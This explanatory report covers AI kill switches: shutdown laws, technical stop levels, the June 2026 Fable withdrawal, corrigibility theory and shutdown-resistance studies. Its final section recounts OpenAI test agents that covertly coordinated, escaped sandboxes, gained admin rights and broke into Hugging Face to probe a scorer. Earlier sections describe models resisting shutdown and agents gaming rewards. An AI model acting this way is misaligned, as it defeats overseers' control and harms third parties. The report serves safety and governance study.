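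Officials can also make honest mistakes. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists what officials would need to know before ordering a stop: where the incident originates, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention (it may not be the developer), and how to verify that it worked. An official who can't answer these questions will be tempted to order a broad shutdown, which does more collateral damage. If a mistaken order lasted the five days that the secretary may take to answer a petition, a company earning $20 million a day would lose $100 million. That equals the economic damage threshold for a covered incident, and it excludes the losses of the company's customers.

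TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same worry about businesses that depend on a model. H.R. 9917 would partly address this by requiring the department to consider gradual measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling an ability, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. Moving to a backup would work best for customers who had tested it beforehand.

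Shutting down a model could also hurt the people defending against an attack. Suppose criminals and a hospital's security team use the same model. Both would lose access in a complete shutdown, but the criminals might have a second model ready while the hospital did not. The bill would allow the secretary to suspend only particular accounts or patterns of use, which is better if officials can tell the two groups apart. In a fast attack they may not be able to, and whether to shut the model down completely then depends on whether it is helping the attackers more than the defenders.

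Some objections would apply even to a perfectly informed and honest government. DW notes that the US bill would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies, whose staff would have to carry out the order. A company might also cite an aggressive government power as a reason to support a weaker law. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that this would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

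Requiring a court to approve a stop order beforehand protects companies better against abuse, but approval can take longer than the incident lasts. One compromise would let officials order a stop at once but have the order lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a judge extended it. H.R. 9917 sets no expiry date. Adding one would end a mistaken or malicious shutdown by default, though judges would have to assess difficult technical evidence within three days.

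## What a kill switch can and cannot stop

A frontier model runs on many computers at once, so "there's no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026). Feldgoise and colleagues, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe kill switches at several levels, from the software down to the power supply. At each level, somebody has technical control of the switch, and the stop can be narrow or broad. For example, an operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

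Stopping a model does not necessarily stop the program that acts on its output. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) explains that a model asked to send an email only produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the mail account then sends the email. The model and the program often run on different firms' servers. Suppose a travel agency's AI agent starts booking the wrong flights. If the agency shuts down its program, the model is still available to everyone else. If the model's developer cuts the agency off instead, the program may still make the bookings the model has already requested.

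### Five levels

The times in this table are rough estimates for someone who has already decided to act and knows the target.

| Level | Who holds the switch | Time to act | What stops | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running process | The firm running the agent, or its cloud provider | Seconds | This agent's next steps | The agent's useful work, which may end half done |
| Account or interface | The model's developer, or the services that the agent uses | Seconds for one account, hours for a whole model | Access to the model or to a tool | Legitimate work through the same account or model |
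| Network | The data centre, an internet provider or the target of an attack | Minutes to hours | Traffic to and from the blocked addresses | Everyone else at those addresses |
| Chip | The data centre, or under some proposals the chip maker or a regulator | Minutes | All computing on that chip | Other work on the same chip |
| Power | The data centre or the electricity company | Minutes, if the backup supply goes off too | Everything in the building | Computing that has nothing to do with AI |

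Killing an agent's running process is the quickest and narrowest option, but a person or another program can restart it elsewhere. Revoking the agent's passwords and digital keys is more thorough. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. According to TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*, such controls sit outside the model's reasoning loop so that the agent can't override them. An operator still has to revoke every credential that matters, because an agent that loses one tool may try another.

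Blocking an agent's network addresses can cut it off from its target, but doesn't stop it from running, and it may come back from another address. This is the only level at which a victim can act without help from the agent's owner.

Switches built into chips could work even if the data centre did not cooperate. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the technological readiness of controls inside chips as low and of controls at the data centre as high.

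A licence that needs constant renewal could also stop a chip by mistake. Under Nitzberg's proposal of a message every minute, a chip would need 525,600 messages a year. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of getting lost, independently of the others, the chip would have a 41% chance of at least one false stop a year. Waiting for three missed messages in a row would almost eliminate these false stops, but it would delay a real stop by about two minutes. It would not prevent a false stop if a network failure blocked every message for an hour.

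Cutting the power needs no new technology, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that data centres have backup power as well as a main supply. It recommends keeping AI chips separate from other important computing, so that an emergency shutdown does not shut down both. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* notes that companies could bypass grid controls by generating their own power.

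### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a version with some safeguards lifted, Claude Mythos 5, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. In Fable, extra software diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, the company received a US export control directive, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Perez writes that the company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. An Axios headline that Perez cites gave the deadline as 90 minutes. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos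 AI models* (2026) reported that access ended late that evening, within about seven hours of the directive.

The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers had used the model to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find, and that the finding did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

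Restoring access took much longer. On 26 June the government let Anthropic redeploy Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the demonstrated bypass. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's customers worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal, and to customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services soon afterwards. Some users complained that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks than before.

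The case shows that a cooperative developer can withdraw a hosted model from a huge number of users within hours. Because nobody had built a narrower way to stop the model, an order about foreigners cut off Americans too. Anthropic's other models stayed online as substitutes, which limited the disruption.

This case is much weaker evidence about what would happen in an emergency. Fable was not malfunctioning, had not spread to servers outside the company's control and did not resist. The government also named the two models, so nobody had to search for the source of a problem. The order concerned access, so it does not show how quickly a company could halt agents running on its own machines, where the July intrusion began.

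### Copies and open weights

Anthropic could withdraw its models because users reached them through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. But someone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it on other servers. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and no order can reliably recall every copy. Barnett and colleagues say preventing the use of powerful models then becomes "very challenging".

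Developers might one day build models that run only on particular hardware, or that nobody can retrain to unlock dangerous abilities, but Barnett and colleagues rated both ideas as low in readiness. Restricting the release of weights faces no technological hurdle. The last dependable chance to stop an open model is therefore before its developer publishes the weights.

Proposed shutdown laws have the same gap. The kill switch bill before the U.S. House of Representatives covers companies that offer a model through an interface, a hosted service or something similar, so it might not cover a company that only publishes weights. California's vetoed 2024 bill required a "full shutdown" only of copies under the developer's control. That limit is sensible, since a developer can't promise to shut down copies it doesn't control, but it leaves out the copies that are hardest to stop.

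A system that copied itself would create a similar problem without anyone publishing anything. Suppose a rogue model has 1,000 copies and a coordinated shutdown reaches 99% of them. If every remaining copy, old or new, makes one more each day, the ten survivors will become more than 1,000 within a week. The largest models need a lot of expensive hardware, which would probably slow this down, but shutting down 99% of the copies would still only delay the spread.

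Vox suggests that stopping such a system might require shutting down large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures: a global internet shutdown, specialised AI tools, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can destroy electronics over a wide area. Vermeer told Hall that stopping AI on a global scale would be almost impossible, but that local measures could be enough for the incidents so far.

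### Actions already taken, and services that depend on the model

Stopping an agent does not undo what it has done. Perez lists messages, payments, orders and changed records among the effects that remain after a stop at any level. Tasks the agent has already scheduled may still run, so a clean stop has to cancel each of them. Cutting the power can make recovery harder, because it may corrupt the logs needed to work out what to repair.

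In one of Perez's hypothetical scenarios, an agent that controls energy allocation diverts electricity to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Switching off the agent doesn't restart the plants. They regain capacity over several days, and people have no other supply in the meantime.

Shutting down an AI can also be dangerous if a service depends on it. An earlier edition of the Singapore agenda, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), gives the example of driving, where another system has to take over after a shutdown. If a car's AI stops steering at 100 km/h, the passengers are worse off than if it had pulled over first. A hospital or power grid that depends on an AI also needs a tested replacement.

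### Not knowing which system to stop

In the July 2026 incident, Hugging Face stopped an intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A victim can sometimes block an attack this way, but the agents behind it may continue elsewhere.

Feldgoise and colleagues contrast two kinds of incident. If a criminal misuses a commercial model, the developer can block an address or account. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, stopping it may take a combination of broader measures and far more coordination. Suppose investigators know that one of five equally popular models is behind an attack but can't tell which. Shutting down all five would stop the attack if it runs on the developers' servers, but four-fifths of the users who lost access would have been using a model that wasn't involved.

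### How industrial plants stop

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency shutdown systems that companies and regulators have refined over decades. When a sensor reading, such as pressure, crosses a set threshold, a controller operates valves in a particular order to bring the plant to a safe state. The order matters because an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or leak that the shutdown is meant to prevent. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also triggers the shutdown, so a fault is more likely to stop the plant than to leave it running unprotected.

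A kill switch works best if it is independent of the process it stops. Suppose a plant has two shutdown layers, each of which fails once in 100 emergencies. If the failures are independent, both layers fail once in 10,000 emergencies. If there is also a 1-in-500 chance of a fault that disables both, they both fail about once in 480. An AI company would lose this independence if its shutdown tool ran on servers the agent could change, or if the monitor shared the agent's blind spots.

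Testing matters because a fault in a kill switch can go unnoticed until someone needs the switch. Suppose a switch breaks once every ten years on average. With yearly tests, a fault goes unfound for six months on average, so the switch is out of order about 5% of the time. Monthly tests reduce that to about 0.4%. AI companies change their models and software much more often than a refinery changes its valves, so they would also have to test the switch after each major change. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants recommended a US response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such exercises give people practice in making decisions, but they don't test whether the switches work.

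Perez finds little in AI governance that resembles the industrial rules. Only seven of forty laws, standards and company frameworks contain binding requirements for stopping, and none covers servers, chips or the power supply. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to halt "in a safe state" but does not define that state. The published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or halting development or release, but not for halting a model already running. The companies have other procedures, including OpenAI's 30-minute rule for unexplained alerts.

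Industrial shutdown systems also fail. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, control room staff misread several alarms, and a toxic release killed four workers. AI monitors have a similar weakness. Axios reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, the company's monitoring caught only eight of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and never caught 20 of them.

Attackers can target the shutdown system itself. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI agent that obeys anyone who orders it to stop is vulnerable too. In a case Perez cites, a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's, and the agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights.

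Even a correct shutdown can end in disaster if nobody secures whatever depended on the system. In July 2013 a fire broke out on a parked oil train above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. Firefighters followed railway instructions and shut down the locomotive's engine, which had been supplying the air brakes. The pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. For an AI system, the equivalent precaution would be to check what depends on it before switching it off.

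### Useless, or one necessary layer?

Critics argue that the idea of a switch is misleading. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that it is "reductive" to boil a complex web of technologies down to a single switch. Sienicki and Sienicki think a switch is most useful as part of a wider intervention plan. It works if people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard.

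Perez's analysis of 1,213 incidents from a public database of AI harms gives the critics some support. In 80% of the incidents, nobody stopped the system while the harm was happening. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical mechanism in the system itself. Another 34 came from infrastructure providers that cut the system off, and the rest came from companies, regulators and courts.

The data do not show that switches fail when people have them. In 35 incidents with highly autonomous systems, a stop would have been possible but something needed for it was missing, and in 30 of these the missing element was the technology. That is a reason to build switches, although only six of the 30 incidents involved software agents and most of the others involved vehicles or robots. The database also undercounts successes, because a switch that prevents harm rarely makes the news. Two language models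 did the initial coding. They agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible.

Both sides can be right if one is counting incidents and the other is counting damage. Suppose 99 local incidents would each cause $1 million of damage, and in one other incident a system would spread worldwide and cause $1 billion of damage. A switch that stops only the local incidents works in 99% of cases but prevents about 9% of the damage.

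But a global incident may begin as a local one, and a company that stops an agent before it copies itself elsewhere also prevents the later damage. A kill switch is therefore most valuable early, while the agent is still in one place and the company can reach it.

Kill switches are useful for hosted models with cooperative owners, as the June case shows, but nearly useless for published weights and for systems that have already spread. A switch could even do harm if, because of it, a company released a system it would otherwise have kept back. To count as a safeguard, a switch needs a tested fallback for the services that depend on the model, limits on where copies can go, and options for partial as well as full shutdown. Lieu defends the House bill on this last point, saying that there is now nothing between "do nothing" and "a shutdown felt around the world".

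## Whether an AI would let itself be switched off

A kill switch is much more dependable if the AI does nothing to stop people from using it. Anthropic's models did not resist their withdrawal in June 2026, but researchers have argued for almost two decades that more capable systems might, even if nobody gives them a survival instinct.

### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro pointed out that staying on helps a system achieve almost any goal. Russell later put it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. It succeeds 95% of the time if it leaves the switch alone and 100% of the time if it disables the switch first. The robot places no value on its own existence, but if it simply maximises its chance of success, it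 will disable the switch.

Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 as "instrumental convergence", the idea that a few subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals. Keeping one's current goals is another of these subgoals. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) explains that an agent usually achieves less of its present goal if people give it a different one, so it has a reason to resist correction as well as shutdown.

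Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that agents do not pursue everything that would help them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. A robot that also cared about its owner's wishes might leave its off switch alone. The argument that an AI would resist shutdown therefore shows that most goals provide some reason to avoid it, but not that this reason outweighs all others. To support fears of human extinction, the argument would have to show that this reason outweighs even a catastrophe for humanity.

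### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated the argument mathematically. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and always follows the best possible plan. Shutdown is a state it can never leave. They define power as the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that is off has a power of 1/2, because it only ever receives one state's reward. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

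"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, the best plan for most reward functions avoids shutdown. Suppose an agent cares about its long-run average reward and can settle in any of ten states, including shutdown. Take any ten different rewards and assign them to the states in every possible order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in a tenth of the orders, so the best plan avoids it in the other nine tenths. In the video game Pac-Man, staying alive is likewise the best plan for most reward functions, though few of them resemble the game's real score.

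The theorems cover only perfect planners in finite environments, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to many other ways of making decisions. Thorstad's more serious criticism is that we can't tell which goals an agent will have by counting the possible ones. A person could harm an old lady at a crossing in many ways and help her in only a few, but a decent person is still unlikely to harm her. Turner and colleagues themselves note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

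Thorstad also shows that the counting can give the opposite answer. Suppose the designers replace the single shutdown state with 91 harmless ones, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. The highest reward now falls among these 91 of the 100 states in 91% of the orders, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose a harmless state. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, but then we can predict little about what it will do from the number of states.

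*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, applies the theory to agents that meet a new situation after training. It assumes that an agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. Thorstad finds this implausible, because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. His objection is fair for models with broad training, but the theorems still suggest that accepting shutdown is a fairly specific property that developers should not expect to get by accident.

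### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy, a machine that is unsure what people want, is the basis of the off-switch game, which Russell devised with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues. The machine tries to do what is best for a human. It is considering an act and has three options:

1. It can act at once, bypassing the human.
2. It can propose the act and wait, so that the human either allows it or switches the machine off.
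3. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.7 to the act being worth +10 and 0.3 to it being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. A human who always judged correctly would allow the good act and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The machine would therefore defer, because the human would switch it off only if the act was bad.

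Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

This is more than 1 only if *e* is below 6/13, or about 0.46. The machine would therefore defer even to a fairly poor judge, as long as it remained this unsure. The table shows what happens as the machine becomes more certain that the act is good.

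| Probability that the act is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Defers if the human's error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never, if the human makes any errors |

A machine that is certain what people want has no reason to let a human decide whether to switch it off, because the human's decision can't improve on its own and could be mistaken. Sometimes a machine shouldn't defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But this is a problem for oversight, because a system that keeps learning what people want has less and less reason to defer to them. Developers could make the machine less certain than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful,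 especially if it had many options to choose from.

The game also assumes that the machine can learn the act's value only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide whether to act. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that both players see the whole situation. Even a perfectly rational human may then stop a good act because they lack information the machine has, so the machine can sometimes do better by acting without asking.

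### If the machine is wrong about people

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the machine's uncertainty helps only if its designers have programmed it correctly. In one example, an AI chooses between a safe act worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that its code contains a sign error, which makes it count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. An AI with this error prefers the risky act whether the act is really worth 2 or −50, so nothing the human tells it will change its choice, and it ignores an order to shut down. The act is harmful in half of the cases with the error, or 5% of all cases. The resulting average loss of 2.5 is more than the AI can gain in the remaining cases, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

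If the designers instead hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders, the human can ask for the safe act and switch the AI off if it starts the risky one. The expected value is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This safeguard fails again if the AI finds a way to avoid situations where the button works. Carey's objection is strong because people most need an off switch when something else about the system has already gone wrong.

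Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that obedience also has a drawback. If people sometimes give orders that go against their own preferences, a robot that correctly infers those preferences serves people better than one that always obeys. As it learns their preferences, it obeys less often, until it follows only orders to do what it would have done anyway.

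This assumes that the robot has a correct model of people. If the model leaves out something they care about, the robot becomes overconfident and disobeys when it should not. If it includes irrelevant things, the robot obeys more. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. That seems right especially for shutdown orders, since a mistaken shutdown usually does less harm than a mistaken refusal, unless a service depends on the system.

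### Corrigibility and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. It has to do at least four things:

- tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to change it or switch it off
- refrain from manipulating or deceiving its programmers
- repair broken safety measures, or at least report them
- preserve people's ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems

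Rewarding shutdown is not enough alone. Suppose a machine expects its normal work to be worth 100. If shutting down when someone presses the off button is worth 0, the machine has a reason to prevent the press. If shutting down is worth 150, it has a reason to cause the press, and might do harm on purpose so that people switch it off. A reward of exactly 100 would remove both incentives, but only until the expected value of its normal work changed.

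Utility indifference, a technique by Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford, adjusts the reward continually. Let *N* be the value of normal work and *S* a score for shutting down properly. After a press, the machine receives

*S* + (expected *N* without a press − expected *S* with a press).

The machine's expected total is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up anything to change the odds of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, the machine can no longer affect the part in brackets and can increase only *S*, so it shuts down.

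Soares and colleagues found that a machine can have an incentive to arrange its own shutdown if it is compensated with the reward it expects when the button is not pressed. Suppose a machine gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can build an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected reward without a press rises to 10. The machine receives that amount as compensation after tails too, which doubles its overall expected reward. A machine that could not reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after tails, so that people would press it.

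Penalising a machine for resisting shutdown may not stop it from resisting. Soares and colleagues expect that a machine with a reason to deceive its programmers would look for methods the penalty does not cover. A large enough gain from the task could also outweigh any finite penalty. According to Perez, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* therefore argues that the penalty for evading shutdown should be "infinitely larger" than the value of any task. But Soares and colleagues warn that a machine told to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else might use vast resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

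*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of shutting down. If such an AI escaped human control, it would switch itself off. The obvious objection is that it might manipulate or threaten people into switching it off. The paper treats this problem as less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

### Thornley's theorems and proposal

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

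*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the first theorem. It relies on six assumptions, most of them standard in decision theory, such as that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A more contentious assumption is that the agent does not care whether it has tampered with the shutdown button, only about what happens as a result. Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Many agents would expect to achieve more by staying on, so they would try to prevent the press.

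Thornley also found that more patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the shutdown button. Suppose an agent receives 1 unit of reward a day and values each day's reward at 90% of the previous day's. An endless future is then worth 10 units to it. At 99%, the same future is worth 100, so the agent has ten times as much to lose from shutdown. This is a problem because agents need patience for long projects.

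Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting but still drop it when its owner says so. An urgent request to shut down is likewise evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will be reluctant to disobey them. This argument is convincing for a broadly well-meaning agent, but less reassuring for one whose values have gone wrong, which is the kind people most need to be able to stop.

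Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers ten coins to five if both runs last an hour, but has no preference between a one-hour run and a two-hour run. It therefore has no reason to prolong its run by resisting shutdown. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained small agents this way in simple grid worlds, where they could collect coins and press a button that delayed shutdown. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between short and long runs and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

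Thorstad argues that agents are much less useful if they are neutral about how long they run. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 1,000, an ordinary agent always chooses the long run and gets 1,000, while a neutral agent chooses it half the time and gets about 500 on average. This loss is partly intended, since an agent that does whatever it takes to collect more coins is hard to stop. People could also decide how long the agent should run. But the loss would matter for a robot that has to recharge its own battery. Results from grid worlds also do not show that the method works in a frontier model.

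### Shutdown experiments and what they show

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) tested 13 leading models and found that some often resisted shutdown during a task, sometimes even when explicitly told to allow it. Another 2026 study, on "peer preservation", examined whether models would also protect other models from shutdown.

Researchers disagree about what such results mean. According to Thorstad, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. This suggests the models had misunderstood conflicting instructions rather than tried to survive. Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the resistance remaining after clearer instructions came from one model, Grok 4.

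These are good reasons not to infer a general drive to survive. But an AI that misunderstands a shutdown order would also be a problem in an emergency, when people may not have time to word the order carefully. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test, which should help researchers study more than one task. Good results would not show that a system would still accept shutdown once it was more powerful, because a system planning a treacherous turn would accept it while weak.

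### Why the next model may not inherit the property

Even if a developer trains a model that reliably accepts shutdown, the model's successor will do so only if the successor's own training produces the same behavior. People running that training can repeat what worked and test the result, but if AI does most of the work, much depends on whether the AI makes any effort to preserve this behavior.

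A machine with utility indifference would have no incentive to make sure that the software it writes obeys shutdown commands. In an example by Soares and colleagues, such a machine has to write software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose software that halts safely on command is worth 100 to the project, and software that ignores the command is worth 101 because it takes less time to write. The machine chooses the second version, however much damage the machinery might do after a shutdown order. This is because, when the shutdown button is pressed, utility indifference makes up for any points the machine loses by shutting down badly.

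Soares and colleagues prove this for an idealised agent, not for today's language models. But something similar could happen without hostility or a formal utility function. If a company asks AI researchers to raise a model's test scores as fast as possible, and the scores do not measure whether the model accepts shutdown, the researchers have little reason to spend time or computing power on making sure it does.

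Fast growth also means more generations of models, any of which might no longer let itself be switched off. As with repeated rounds of oversight, even a small chance of this in each generation adds up quickly if a new model arrives every month. Regular testing should improve the odds, but each round of tests would have to be finished within that month.

There are reasons to be more optimistic. If successor models learn from similar data by similar methods, they will probably acquire similar dispositions, much as Thorstad expects models to apply familiar lessons to new situations. This argument is weaker if a sudden jump in capability comes from a new training method. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Christiano thinks rewarding deference in training could make corrigibility stable. A corrigible model might then help people find and correct faults in the next one.

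An AI's willingness to be switched off also has to last as it becomes much more capable. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a corrigible superintelligence would have to accept constraints that it could overcome. A weaker model's record of accepting shutdown is poor evidence that a much stronger one would, so developers would need to test each new model's response to shutdown before letting it help design the next.

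## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, step by step

An AI's willingness to be switched off matters only once somebody tries to do so. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing reached the internet without permission. The alert that led staff to shut them down came 54 days later. By then, agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published the times of the main events in a technical report, so outsiders can calculate how long each step of oversight took.

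### From a note to a break-in

OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes and meant to keep most of them apart from each other and off the internet. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on a software service that many agents shared, asking for the file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. On 26 May, agents used the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

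A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the shared service, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI blocked the flaw the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC, agents were on the internet again, and they had a new message board later that day.

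On 10 July they found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, and at 16:07 on 11 July they ran their first commands on the company's servers. In under 13 hours they went from access to one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing whose AI was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data.

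The decisive alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems. During the investigation, staff found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials because of the attack. OpenAI realised from this that its own agents were the intruders.

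### Why the agents did it

In the test, called ExploitGym, agents try to break into a program through one specified weakness. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some of these were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the required answers, but expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained them. Most agents that joined the attack were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed without the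 break-in by submitting the answers they had.

Training had encouraged this behaviour. In one case, an agent exploited a loophole to copy the answer it was supposed to work out, and received a high reward. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in this way increasingly often during one of the training runs used to produce the main model, an internal prototype trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised messages resulted from training agents to work in teams.

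### How long each step took

| Period | Length | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| First internet access (26 May) to first sighting by staff (late May) | A few days at most | Observing |
| First sighting to the alert of 27 June | About a month | Judging: the signs did not reach the people in charge of incident response |
| Alert of 27 June to the investigation of 5 July | 8 days | Deciding: staff let the test continue |
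| Tests resume (7 July) to first commands at Hugging Face (11 July) | 4 days | Observing |
| First commands at Hugging Face to the decisive alert (19 July) | 7 days 20 hours | Observing |
| Decisive alert to the first stopped runs | 5 hours 34 minutes | Judging and deciding |
| First stopped runs to the shutdown of the last known version of the model (29 July) | 10 days | Stopping and confirming |

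Some people therefore noticed the problem during the 54 days. Staff had seen signs of it by the end of May, and on 27 June the responders to an alert knew about both the message board and the test behind it. The decisive alert came 22 days later.

OpenAI's report does not explain why the staff on call let the test continue. This may be partly because suspicious network activity looks normal in a test of hacking ability, as the deletions did in the Claude Code case. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance. OpenAI says that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. It is now writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run or approve a restart. The July repair closed one security gap but did not stop the agents from looking for others, and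 they soon found one.

On 19 July, staff took only five and a half hours to judge the situation and decide what to do, but the agents kept working during that time. The agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of OpenAI's own servers. At 17:34, three minutes before staff began stopping the runs, an agent solved its assigned task.

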